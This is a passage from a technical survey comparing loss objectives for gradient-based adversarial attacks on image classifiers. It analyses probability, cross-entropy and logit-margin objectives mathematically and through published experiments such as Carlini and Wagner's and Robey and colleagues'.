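Optimisation theory uses a stricter definition, under which a function is smooth if its gradient changes by at most some constant times the distance moved, and a smaller constant means a smoother function. By this standard, taking the logarithm makes the function less smooth. In the two-class model, the curvature of $p$ as a function of $z$ never exceeds about 0.096 in size, while the curvature of $\ln p$ reaches 0.25. The maximum slope also rises, from 0.25 to 1.

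| $z$ | $p$ | Slope of $p$ | Curvature of $p$ | Slope of $\ln p$ | Curvature of $\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | −0.000045 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.99 | −0.0066 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.88 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.080 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.0066 | −0.0066 | 0.0067 | −0.0066 |

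The improvement is in the upper rows. At $z = -10$ the two curvatures have the same size, but the slope of $\ln p$ is 22,000 times as large. For an algorithm, the important quantity is the rate at which the slope changes relative to its size. For $p$ this relative rate is $1-2p$, so at small probabilities the slope grows by a factor of about $e$ with each unit of $z$. For $\ln p$ its absolute value is only $p$, so the slope stays almost constant until the attack is close to success. The sign of the curvature also improves, because $\ln p$ is concave everywhere.

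A standard safe step size for gradient ascent is one divided by the objective's largest curvature. This gives a step size of about 10.4 for $p$ and 4 for $\ln p$. Starting from $z = -10$ with these step sizes, gradient ascent takes about 2,100 steps to reach $p = 1/2$ when maximizing $p$ and three when maximizing $\ln p$.

### The time needed to climb from −10 to 0

Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely many infinitely short steps, removes the choice of step size from the comparison. Suppose the rival's logit stays at 0 and the target's logit $z$ must rise from −10 to 0, at a speed equal to the slope of the objective. Climbing the probability gives

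$$\frac{dz}{ds} = p(1-p) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}},$$

where $s$ is time. The total time is the integral of the inverse speed:

$$\int_{-10}^{0}\left(2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}\right)dz = 20 + e^{10} - e^{-10} \approx 22{,}046$$

Climbing the logarithm gives a speed of $1-p = 1/(1+e^z)$, and the time is

$$\int_{-10}^{0}\left(1 + e^{z}\right)dz = 11 - e^{-10} \approx 11.$$

Starting from a logit gap of −14, the search takes about 1.2 million units of time when it maximizes probability and about 15 when it minimizes cross-entropy. The time grows exponentially with the size of the initial gap under probability and in proportion to it under cross-entropy.

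In a deep network, the two flows still pass through the same inputs in the same order, but taking the logarithm multiplies the speed at each input by $1/p_t$. A flow that ends on a false peak therefore ends there under either objective, though it arrives sooner with the logarithm.

The benefit also depends on which label's probability goes into the logarithm. The usual untargeted attack raises $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label and $p_y$ starts near 1. In the two-class example, the slope of this objective is $1 - p_y$, the small probability of the wrong label. The climb from −10 to 0 takes $9 + e^{10}$, or about 22,035, units of time, only slightly less than with the plain probability. Convexity doesn't help either, because this attacker is maximising a convex function. A targeted attack, which lowers the cross-entropy of the wrong label, reaches the same point in 11 units.

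### Where the scale matters

A step of $\eta\nabla p$ equals a step of $\eta p\,\nabla\ln p$, so an attacker who climbs the probability with a fixed step size $\eta$ is climbing its logarithm with a step size proportional to $p$. Dividing each step by $p$ would correct this without changing the objective. Other parts of an attack depend on the objective's scale in ways that are harder to correct.

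A penalty on distance is one of them. In the two-class linear model with weights of length 1, an attacker who starts at $z = -10$ and moves a distance $d$ along the weights reaches $z = -10 + d$. The closest input with $p = 0.5$ is at $d = 10$. In the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues with cross-entropy, the attacker minimises $c\,d - \ln p$. The slope with respect to $d$ is $c - (1-p)$, so the search stops where $p = 1 - c$. Setting $c = 0.5$ gives exactly $d = 10$, and a slightly smaller $c$ gives an input just past the boundary.

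If the attacker minimises $c\,d - p$ instead, the search leaves the clean input only when $c$ is below 0.000045. It then stops only where the slope of $p$ has fallen back to $c$, at a distance of at least 20, which is twice as far as necessary. A minimiser that compared all distances would do better but would still miss the closest adversarial input, because as $c$ decreases past about 0.074, the best distance jumps from 0 to about 12.4 and skips every distance in between.

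With momentum, which adds a fraction of the accumulated earlier gradients to the new one, taking the logarithm can change the direction of a step as well as its length. Suppose the gradient of $\ln p$ is (1, 1) when $p$ is 0.001 and (−0.5, 1) at the next step, when $p$ is 0.01. With a fraction of 0.9, the accumulated gradient is (0.4, 1.9). For the probability itself, the two gradients are (0.001, 0.001) and (−0.005, 0.01), which accumulate to (−0.0041, 0.0109). The first entry has the opposite sign, so even steps that use only the sign of each entry differ. Later gradients count for more under the probability because $p$ has risen. An attacker who divides each gradient by its length before adding it avoids this difference.

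Adam, an adaptive optimiser, divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. This cancels a constant factor in the gradients, apart from the effect of a tiny number that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero, but it does not cancel the factor $1/p$, because that factor changes from step to step.

Taking the logarithm makes a Newton step move towards the target instead of away from it, but the step can still be far too long. Its length on cross-entropy is $1/p$, which is about 22,000 at $z = -10$, where a move of 10 would be enough. This happens because Newton's method divides by the curvature, which is close to zero there, so the attacker has to cap the step length. With images, the Hessian of a linear model also has no inverse, because softmax contributes curvature in at most $K-1$ independent directions for $K$ classes, while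 the input has thousands of entries. Newton's method then needs an extra regularising term.

Rounding is another exception, since a probability too small for the computer to store can have a logarithm of quite ordinary size.

Taking the logarithm changes the most when an attack targets several outputs at once. The gradient of $\sum_i \ln p_i$ is $\sum_i \nabla p_i / p_i$, which gives extra weight to the least likely terms and generally points in a different direction from the gradient of $\sum_i p_i$. A sum of convex functions is convex, so a sum of cross-entropies is convex in the logits. A sum of probabilities need not be convex, and it can have local maxima that are not global even when each probability has none.

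Taking the logarithm can also change which input is best. Suppose an attacker wants one change that works on two images at once. One candidate gives the wanted classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and another gives 0.45 and 0.45. The first candidate has the higher sum of probabilities (0.99 against 0.90), but the second has the lower sum of cross-entropies (1.6 against 4.6), so it is the better one under that objective. If there are only two classes, the first candidate fools the network on one image and the second on neither, so minimising cross-entropy selects the candidate with fewer successes. The second may still be a better starting point for further search, since it puts both images close to the boundary. For a text, the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole text's probability, so the gradient of their sum has the same direction as the gradient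 of that probability, but not generally the same direction as the gradient of the sum of the token probabilities.

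## Probability, log-probability and margin compared on image classifiers

In a two-class linear model, the probability of an unlikely target is much harder to increase by gradient ascent than its logarithm, while the logarithm and the margin are about equally easy to increase. Trained networks have more classes and are not linear, so we need experiments to find out whether they behave the same way. Carlini and Wagner ran one attack with seven objectives and recorded how often it succeeded and how much it changed the image.

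### Seven objectives in one attack

The attack is a penalty method with the constant $c$ on the loss term:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the original image and $f$ is the objective under test. Carlini and Wagner wanted each $f$ to be zero or less exactly when the network assigns the target class $t$. In the table, $p_r$ and $z_r$ are the highest probability and logit among the other classes, $(a)^+$ is the larger of $a$ and 0, and $\mathrm{softplus}(a) = \ln(1+e^a)$. The last three columns give the mean Euclidean size of the change, with the success rate in brackets.

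| Objective | Formula as printed | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\mathrm{loss}_t + 1$, with cross-entropy as the loss | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| $f_2$ | $(p_r - p_t)^+$ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(p_r - p_t) - \ln 2$ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - p_t)^+$ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
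| $f_5$ | $-\ln(2p_t - 2)$ | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| $f_6$ | $(z_r - z_t)^+$ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(z_r - z_t) - \ln 2$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

These figures are for 1,000 random instances of the average case, in which the target is drawn at random from the wrong classes. For each objective, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for $c$, with 10,000 steps of Adam in each round. They found the same ranking on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, but printed only the results for the digits.

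The three result columns differ in how the attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Projected descent clips each pixel to this range after every step. It enforces no other constraint here because this attack has no fixed limit $\varepsilon$ on the change. Clipped descent lets pixels go out of range and clips them inside the objective, so an out-of-range pixel has zero gradient and can get stuck. The change of variables writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which is always in range, and searches over $w$.

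With the change of variables, the objectives built from plain probabilities ($f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$) succeeded about half the time, and the other objectives always succeeded. This fits the analysis of the linear model. With only two classes, $f_2$ is twice $f_4$, so both are flat where the target probability is flat. Applying softplus to the probability margin, as $f_3$ does, hardly helps, because the margin lies between −1 and 1, where the slope of softplus varies between 0.27 and 0.73. So $f_3$ is flat wherever $f_2$ is flat.

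Softplus has a much larger effect on logits. The first term of $f_7$ can be rewritten as

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z_r - z_t) = -\ln \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t} + e^{z_r}},$$

which is the cross-entropy of the target if the target and its strongest rival are the only classes. So $f_7$ is a cross-entropy too, and its mean distortion was within 2% of the logit margin's.

The mean distortions cover only successful attacks, so they are not directly comparable when success rates differ. With the change of variables, $f_2$ has the smallest mean in the table, 3.22, but it failed on 56% of the instances, presumably the harder ones. Carlini and Wagner also targeted every wrong class for each image and reported results for the easiest and the hardest. For $f_6$, which always succeeded, the mean rises from 1.94 for the easiest class to 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. For $f_2$, it falls from 4.55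 to 3.22 to 2.93 because the success rate drops from 80% to 44% to 18%, leaving more of the difficult cases out of the average.

Some of the successes are hardly adversarial inputs in the usual sense, because such large changes can leave very little of the original digit. With projected descent and the hardest class, $f_3$ succeeded 59% of the time with a mean Euclidean distortion of 24.01. The maximum possible is 28, which would require changing every one of the digit's 28 × 28 pixels from black to white or from white to black.

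### The balance between distance and loss

Carlini and Wagner say the results are poor because the gradient grows steeply during the search, so no single $c$ works throughout.

The linear model shows the size of the effect. Take two classes, weights of length 1 and a starting logit difference of −10, and let $d$ be the distance moved along the weights. Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack penalises the squared distance, whose slope is $2d$. With the logit margin, the attack minimises

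$$d^2 + c\,(10-d)^+.$$

When $c$ is below 20, the minimum is at $d = c/2$, short of the boundary, so the attack fails. When $c$ is 20 or more, the minimum is at $d = 10$, the closest input on the boundary. With $c = 20$, the loss has a constant slope of 20 up to the boundary, while the slope of the distance term rises from 0 to 20, so neither term dominates the other.

With $f_4$ the attack minimises $d^2 + c\,(0.5-p)^+$. A search that goes downhill from $d = 0$ stops as soon as $2d$ equals $c\,p(1-p)$, so it reaches the boundary only if $c$ is above about 16,200. At that value of $c$, the loss term has a slope of about 4,050 at the boundary, some 200 times that of the distance term. From a starting difference of −14, the threshold for $c$ is about 880,000, close to the average of $10^6$ that Carlini and Wagner found for $f_4$, and the loss term's slope at the boundary is nearly 8,000 times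 that of the distance term.

This imbalance does no harm in the one-dimensional model, because the loss term switches off at $p = 0.5$ and the search still ends at $d = 10$. But an image has hundreds of directions or more, and the imbalance makes the search follow the steepest fall in the loss and give little weight to distance. That would explain why the mean distortion for the easiest target classes was 5.01 with $f_4$ and 1.94 with $f_6$.

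Cross-entropy has no such problem in the linear model. Its slope falls from $c$ at the start to $c/2$ at the boundary, and the search ends at $d = 10$ when $c = 40$. If the constant is too large, the search ends farther away than necessary, because cross-entropy keeps improving after the attack has succeeded. The search ends at about $d = 11$ when $c = 80$ and about $d = 12.7$ when $c = 400$. With the clipped margin, it ends at $d = 10$ for all of these constants.

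The margin is also more sensitive to the choice of $c$ on real networks. Carlini and Wagner varied $c$ for $f_6$ on the digits from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the images moved further from the originals as $c$ grew. In 70% of cases, the smallest constant that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% it was within 30%.

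### Two formulas that cannot be right

On a fair reading of Carlini and Wagner's results, cross-entropy ($f_1$) ranks fourth of the seven objectives, behind $f_5$, $f_6$ and $f_7$. They describe it as the worst, and point out that it was also the one most often recommended. It had the largest mean distortion in the change-of-variables column, but it succeeded every time, while the smaller means of $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ leave out about half of the instances.

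The explanation through $c$ doesn't apply to it either, because cross-entropy lacks the tiny starting gradient that Carlini and Wagner attribute to $f_1$.

The formulas printed for $f_1$ and $f_5$ cannot have produced a success rate of 100%. The printed $f_1$ equals $\ln p_t + 1$, which is below zero when the target is unlikely, so the clean image would already count as a success under Carlini and Wagner's rule. Minimising it would also push the target probability down. The printed $f_5$ is undefined because it takes the logarithm of $2p_t - 2$, which is never positive when $p_t$ is a probability.

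The simplest correction to $f_5$ drops the $-2$ and gives $-\ln(2p_t)$, which is the cross-entropy of the target minus a constant and reaches zero at $p_t = 0.5$, like $f_4$. Another correction, $\ln(2 - 2p_t)$, keeps every printed symbol, moves only the minus sign, and also reaches zero at $p_t = 0.5$. But in the two-class model its slope has size $p_t$, so it would be as flat as $f_4$ at the start and should have failed about as often. The perfect success rate of $f_5$ therefore favours $-\ln(2p_t)$.

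On that reading, the log-probability did nearly as well as the logit margin, with a mean distortion of 3.58 against 3.47, or about 3% higher. Almost all of the gap between $f_4$ and $f_6$ would then come from the logarithm, and very little from the choice between cross-entropy and margin.

With its sign corrected, $f_1$ becomes $-\ln p_t - 1$, which differs from the corrected $f_5$ only by a constant. (If the logarithm in $f_1$ is to base 2, the two differ only by a factor, which $c$ absorbs.) Objectives that differ by a constant have the same gradient and should lead to the same images, yet $f_1$ needed about 20% more distortion than $f_5$. Some implementation detail must be responsible, perhaps a clip at zero like the one in $f_6$. Carlini and Wagner released code for their three finished attacks in *nn robust attacks*. The code takes a network without its softmax layer, as the logit margin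 requires, but this does not show how they computed $f_1$ and $f_5$. The 4.35 for $f_1$ is weak evidence against cross-entropy because an equivalent objective scored 3.58 in the same experiment.

### Cross-entropy without a distance penalty

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared objectives using targeted attacks that have no constant $c$. They attacked a network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 adversarial images per objective, and counted the steps until the label changed to the target. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same constant, and in the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total.

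| Source of the step | Mean steps, same multiplier | Mean steps, same total change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Gradient of the target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Gradients of the target's and strongest rival's logits | 126 | 95 |

With the same multiplier, sign steps were the fastest, but only because they were much larger. With equal total change, cross-entropy was the fastest and needed the smallest Euclidean change. The number of steps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 for cross-entropy and about 50 for the others.

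The second comparison puts sign steps at a disadvantage. If the absolute changes must add up to a fixed total, the best step under the linear approximation puts more of the change into the pixels with the steepest slopes, which a sign step cannot do. Under the max norm, a sign step would be the best choice.

The result for the two-logit objective is also weaker evidence against the margin than it looks. When a single rival class dominates, cross-entropy and the margin have nearly the same gradient, so attacks using them should start out along the same path. But Ozbulak and colleagues weighted the gradients of the two logits separately to reach a chosen lead for the target, so their objective is not quite the plain margin. The experiment shows that cross-entropy works well for a targeted attack with no penalty to balance, but it doesn't show that the margin is slow.

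The one disadvantage of cross-entropy was that its gradient fades once the network is confident in the target, so the attack could not raise the target's logit beyond a certain level. Attacks using objectives built from logits kept raising it. This matters to an attacker who wants a very confident wrong answer, and Carlini and Wagner's final version of $f_6$ includes a setting for how far the target's logit must exceed the highest other logit.

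Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, considers Carlini and Wagner's attack impractical for training robust networks because it needs many iterations. Ozbulak and colleagues found that computing the margin, the attack's two-logit objective, took only about 3% longer than the fastest alternative. They attribute the slowness instead to the attack's extensive search for the smallest change.

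### A margin between probabilities that works

The results for $f_2$ suggest that a margin should never be taken between probabilities. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, nevertheless built an attack on exactly that quantity and report that it beats the logit margin. Their attack is untargeted and raises

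$$L = p_r - p_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $r$ is the most likely wrong class. Apart from the clipping, this is $f_2$ turned round for an untargeted attack.

The gradient shows how the probability margin is related to the other objectives. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$,

$$\nabla(p_r - p_y) = p_r \nabla \ln p_r - p_y \nabla \ln p_y.$$

The logit margin $z_r - z_y$ equals $\ln p_r - \ln p_y$, so its gradient has two equally weighted parts. One part raises the log-probability of the strongest rival, as a targeted attack does, and the other lowers the log-probability of the correct class, as the usual untargeted attack does. The gradient of the probability margin has the same two parts but gives more weight to the more likely class, which is the correct class until the attack succeeds.

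With two classes, the gradients of both margins point in the same direction, so any difference under sign steps must come from additional classes. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.5 and two rivals have 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives each objective's gradient with respect to the logits, scaled so that the entry for the correct class is −1.

| Objective, to be raised | Correct class | Stronger rival | Weaker rival |
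|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the correct class | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability margin | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Cross-entropy raises every rival class in proportion to its probability, while the logit margin raises only the strongest. The probability margin is in between, and moves towards the logit margin as the strongest rival's probability approaches that of the correct class. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its weights for the two rivals are 0.67 and 0.33. Xie and colleagues see this shift as the advantage of their objective because the attack explores several classes early on and concentrates on one near the boundary.

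The comparison covered 29 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On every network, 100 steps of PGD under a max-norm limit gave a lower robust accuracy with the probability margin than with cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR, a rescaled logit margin. The probability margin's lead over the best of these three was between 0.03 and 1.56 percentage points. It averaged about 0.25 points on ten CIFAR-10 networks, which sort small photographs into ten classes, and 1.3 points on eleven ImageNet networks, which have a thousand classes. The larger lead on ImageNet is consistent with an advantage that comes from the other classes, since such an advantage should grow with their number.

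The exact weights matter little. Xie and colleagues multiplied $p_r$ by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 on six of the networks, and robust accuracy varied by less than 0.6 points. On the three ImageNet networks among them, every factor beat the logit margin.

Their complete method, the Probability Margin Attack, has two stages. The first either raises $p_r$ alone or lowers $p_y$ alone, alternating between restarts, and the second raises the full margin. Xie and colleagues took this schedule from an earlier attack that applies it to the two logits. The complete attack gave lower robust accuracy than any other single attack they tried, but by at most 0.22 points. It lowered accuracy almost as much as AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, in about 3% of the time.

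Sign steps may explain part of the difference from $f_2$, since they keep their full size in flat regions, but they cannot explain all of it. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, and Xie and colleagues also ran their comparison with Adam in place of sign steps, on the same six networks. Every attack became weaker, the probability margin by at least one point, but the probability margin still beat the logit margin on all six networks, by 0.03 to 0.13 points on the CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.9 to 1.2 points on the ImageNet networks.

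The missing distance penalty is a better candidate explanation. An attack with a fixed limit on the change to the input doesn't need a constant to balance two terms, so a gradient that grows during the attack can't upset that balance. The attacks of Xie and colleagues were also untargeted, so they could end at whichever wrong class was closest, whereas attacks using $f_2$ had to reach a randomly chosen class. Networks trained to resist attacks also usually give less extreme probabilities than the ordinary networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked, which makes the flat region less flat. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, they don't show how much each difference contributes.

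The step rule affects the two-stage schedule more. On one CIFAR-10 network, the complete attack left a robust accuracy of 67.72% with sign steps and 71.9% with Adam. With Adam, it did worse on all six networks than using the probability margin throughout.

### Changing the objective during the attack

An attacker can change objectives during a run. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, split a run of PGD into equal stages with a different objective in each. Each stage starts from the final image of the previous one.

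They give a small example of how a single objective can fail. A linear classifier with two inputs and three classes gives the correct class a logit of 0.105 and its rivals −0.442 and −0.488. The first rival is closer in score, but the boundary with the second is closer in distance, at 0.50 against 0.72. The logit margin pursues the first rival and stops at the edge of the allowed set, while cross-entropy gives weight to both and ends up at the second. (The limit that Antoniou and colleagues print is 0.4, which is too small to reach either boundary. With a limit of 0.55 the example works as they describe.)

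The main experiment covered 25 networks trained to resist attacks. Each attack took 100 sign steps from the clean image, with no restarts. The logit margin was the best single objective on average. Cross-entropy beat it on two networks and tied on one, but on another it left robust accuracy at 66.67%, compared with 60.40% for the margin. There was no way to tell in advance which objective would work better on a given network.

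Switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin halfway through the attack beat every objective used alone on all 25 networks. It lowered robust accuracy more than the better of its two components did, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and 2.08 on ImageNet. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR worked about as well. Switching from the logit margin to DLR gained almost nothing, with changes between −0.06 and +0.04 points, which suggests that the two objectives have to differ substantially for switching to help.

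On all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin was better than the reverse order by 0.2 to 0.9 points, though the reverse order still beat either objective alone. This fits the weights in the table above, where cross-entropy gives weight to all the rival classes and the margin to only one.

Antoniou and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two objectives on the CIFAR-10 networks. A weighted sum was sensitive to the weights and never did as well as switching. Running 50 steps with each objective from the clean image, and counting a success if either worked, came closer but was still 0.1 to 0.5 points behind switching, so the second stage benefits from the progress of the first. The distance between successive images shrank as a single-objective search settled down and jumped when the objective changed, which suggests that the switch moves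 the search away from where it had settled.

Xie and colleagues included a switching attack of this kind in their comparison. The table shows robust accuracy for one network for each of their three datasets.

| Attack, 100 steps | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.31% | 44.09% | 59.47% |
| Logit margin | 68.22% | 39.62% | 59.31% |
| Probability margin | 68.10% | 39.47% | 57.97% |
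| Switching objectives | 67.46% | 39.07% | 57.50% |
| Probability Margin Attack, two stages | 67.33% | 38.92% | 57.35% |

Switching beat the plain probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. The two-stage attack beat switching on all 29, mostly by less than 0.2 points, but it also changes objectives. Xie and colleagues got their best results without extra restarts. In that case, the first stage lowers $p_y$ with sign steps, which in exact arithmetic is the same as ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. The strongest single attack in their comparison therefore starts with cross-entropy and finishes with a margin, the order that Antoniou and colleagues found to work best.

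## When the value of the loss guarantees success

The value of the cross-entropy determines the predicted label when there are only two classes. With more classes, there are some values of the loss at which the attack may succeed or fail, so a search that ends at one of them can fail even if it optimises the loss perfectly.

### Thresholds at log 2 and log K

Let $c$ be the class whose cross-entropy the attacker computes, so that $L = -\ln p_c$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. If $p_c$ is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so $c$ is the most probable class. If $p_c$ is below $1/K$, the other $K-1$ classes share more than $(K-1)/K$, so at least one of them has a probability above $1/K$ and is more probable than $c$.

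Between these values, the label depends on how the remaining probability is divided, so neither threshold can be tightened. If the other classes share it equally, each has $(1-p_c)/(K-1)$, which is less than $p_c$ whenever $p_c > 1/K$. If one class has all of it, that class has $1-p_c$, which is more than $p_c$ whenever $p_c < 1/2$.

| Cross-entropy of $c$ | Probability of $c$ | Is $c$ the label? | Targeted attack, $c = t$ | Untargeted attack, $c = y$ |
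|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $\ln 2$ | Above 1/2 | Yes | Success | Failure |
| Between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$ | Between $1/K$ and 1/2 | Either | Either | Either |
| Above $\ln K$ | Below $1/K$ | No | Failure | Success |

With ten classes, the thresholds are 0.693 and 2.303. With a thousand classes, the upper threshold rises to 6.908, and with two classes, both are 0.693.

Consider a classifier with three classes, where the correct class is listed first. If an input gives probabilities of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the loss is 0.916 and the network classifies it correctly. If another gives (0.45, 0.55, 0), the loss is lower, at 0.799, but the network misclassifies it. (Softmax can only approach the zero.) An untargeted attacker who can reach both inputs and maximises cross-entropy chooses the first and fails.

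With the same numbers, the loss can mislead a targeted attacker. If the first class is the target, the first input succeeds, but the second has the lower loss. This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, the target's logit is 0, and its two rivals have logits of $-0.1 + 0.5x$ and $-0.1 - 5x$. The model predicts the target when $x$ is below 0.2. An attack that starts at $x = 1$ and takes small steps to lower the target's cross-entropy stops at about $x = 0.42$, where the loss has its global minimum of 0.80 but the first rival's logit is still 0.11 above the target's.

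### Raising an upper bound

One inequality shows why cross-entropy suits some users better than others:

$$\mathbf{1}[C(x) \neq y] \le -\log_2 p_y$$

If the network mislabels $x$, the left side is 1. Some other class then has at least as much probability as $y$, so $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and the right side is at least 1. If the network labels $x$ correctly, the left side is 0 and the right side cannot be negative.

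The logarithm must be base 2. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for a rival give a loss of 0.713, which is below 1 even though the network is wrong. Dividing the natural cross-entropy by 0.693 converts it to base 2 and doesn't change which input is best.

Training a classifier minimises the average of the right side over the data, which is an upper bound on the error rate. For example, an average cross-entropy of 0.1 means an error rate of at most 14.4%. *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016) uses a related bound for a classifier that samples its label from its predicted probabilities. That bound is exact when all $K$ classes have equal probability and loosens as training moves the probabilities away from equality, so Le Roux updates it during training.

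The same inequality applies to a targeted attacker as to the trainer, with $t$ in place of $y$. The left side is then 1 when the attack fails, and the attacker lowers the right side. Once the right side is below 1, the attack must have succeeded.

An untargeted attacker wants the left side to be 1 but maximises the right side, which is only an upper bound, so raising it doesn't force the left side up. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that maximising the loss does not force the network to make a mistake.

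There is also a lower bound that rises with the cross-entropy of the correct class:

$$1 - K p_y \le \mathbf{1}[C(x) \neq y]$$

The loss alone guarantees that an untargeted attack has succeeded only when it exceeds $\ln K$, which means that $p_y$ is below $1/K$. The attacker must therefore reduce the probability of the correct class to less than 10% with ten classes and less than 0.1% with a thousand. A targeted attacker must raise the target's probability above 50%, however many classes there are.

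### The counterexample of Robey and colleagues

Robey and colleagues argue from the upper bound that attackers and defenders should optimise different functions. In their view, the defender can keep cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises it may fail to find an adversarial input even at the exact maximum. They add that the upper bound can be arbitrarily large while the network classifies the input correctly. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes, $K$, can grow, because the network always misclassifies an input whose loss is above $\ln K$.

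Their first illustration does let the number of classes grow. It compares two lists of probabilities, with the correct class first and a small number $\epsilon$:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{K}+\epsilon,\ \tfrac{1}{K}-\epsilon,\ \tfrac{1}{K},\dots,\tfrac{1}{K}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac12-\epsilon,\ \tfrac12+\epsilon,\ 0,\dots,0\right)$$

Only the second is a mistake. With ten classes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, its loss is 0.71, against 2.21 for the first.

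Two lists of probabilities don't show that a classifier would ever present an attacker with this choice, so Robey and colleagues also give a linear classifier that does. It has two inputs and three classes, with logits

$$Z(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\ -x_1,\ x_1).$$

The clean input is $(0, -1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker may change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Input | Change | Logits | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Label |
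|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.551 | Correct |
| Maximum of the cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.970 | Correct |
| Maximum of the margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.40 | 0.920 | Third class |

An increase in $x_2$ lowers the logit of the correct class. A change in $x_1$ raises one rival and lowers the other by the same amount, and near $x_1 = 0$ the two effects on the cross-entropy almost cancel. The attack on cross-entropy therefore uses the whole distance to change $x_2$. The margin depends only on the stronger rival, so a change in $x_1$ affects it as much as an equal change in $x_2$.

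Robey and colleagues find the maximum of the cross-entropy by inspecting a graph, but a short proof is possible. The maximum lies on the edge of the allowed disc. Let $r$ be its radius and $a > 0$ the size of the change in $x_1$. Along the edge, the cross-entropy is an increasing function of $\ln(2\cosh a) + \sqrt{r^2 - a^2}$, which has the slope

$$\tanh a - \frac{a}{\sqrt{r^2-a^2}}.$$

This is negative for every radius up to 1, because $\tanh a$ is less than $a$ and the square root is less than 1. The best choice is therefore $a = 0$. An adversarial input exists once the radius exceeds $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, so maximising cross-entropy fails to find an existing adversarial input for every radius between 0.71 and 1. Random restarts lead to the same maximum, because it is the only one. They could still help an attacker who checks the label at every step, since the network mislabels about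 5% of the allowed disc.

The failure depends on more than the logarithm. An attacker who lowers the cross-entropy of the third class, as in a targeted attack, reaches a change of about (0.68, 0.42), and the network then chooses the third class. Doubling all three logits doesn't alter any label the network assigns, but it moves the maximum of the correct class's cross-entropy to a change of about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image, and the network mislabels the input after either change.

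Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) published a similar three-class example two years earlier in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that the familiar guarantees for surrogate losses apply to minimising the loss over a network's weights, but not to maximising it over inputs, as an attacker does.

### One search for each wrong class

The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, the Best Targeted Attack or BETA, runs a separate search for every wrong class $j$. Each search raises the logit difference

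$$M_j = Z(x')_j - Z(x')_y,$$

and the attacker keeps the input with the largest result. They prove that if the largest difference over all wrong classes and all allowed inputs is positive, the input that attains it is adversarial. If it is negative, no adversarial input exists within the limit. Replacing the yes-or-no condition with these differences therefore loses nothing, whatever the network.

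The proof assumes that each search finds its exact maximum, which no gradient method can guarantee for a deep network. A positive difference still proves success, but a negative one may only mean the search stopped too early.

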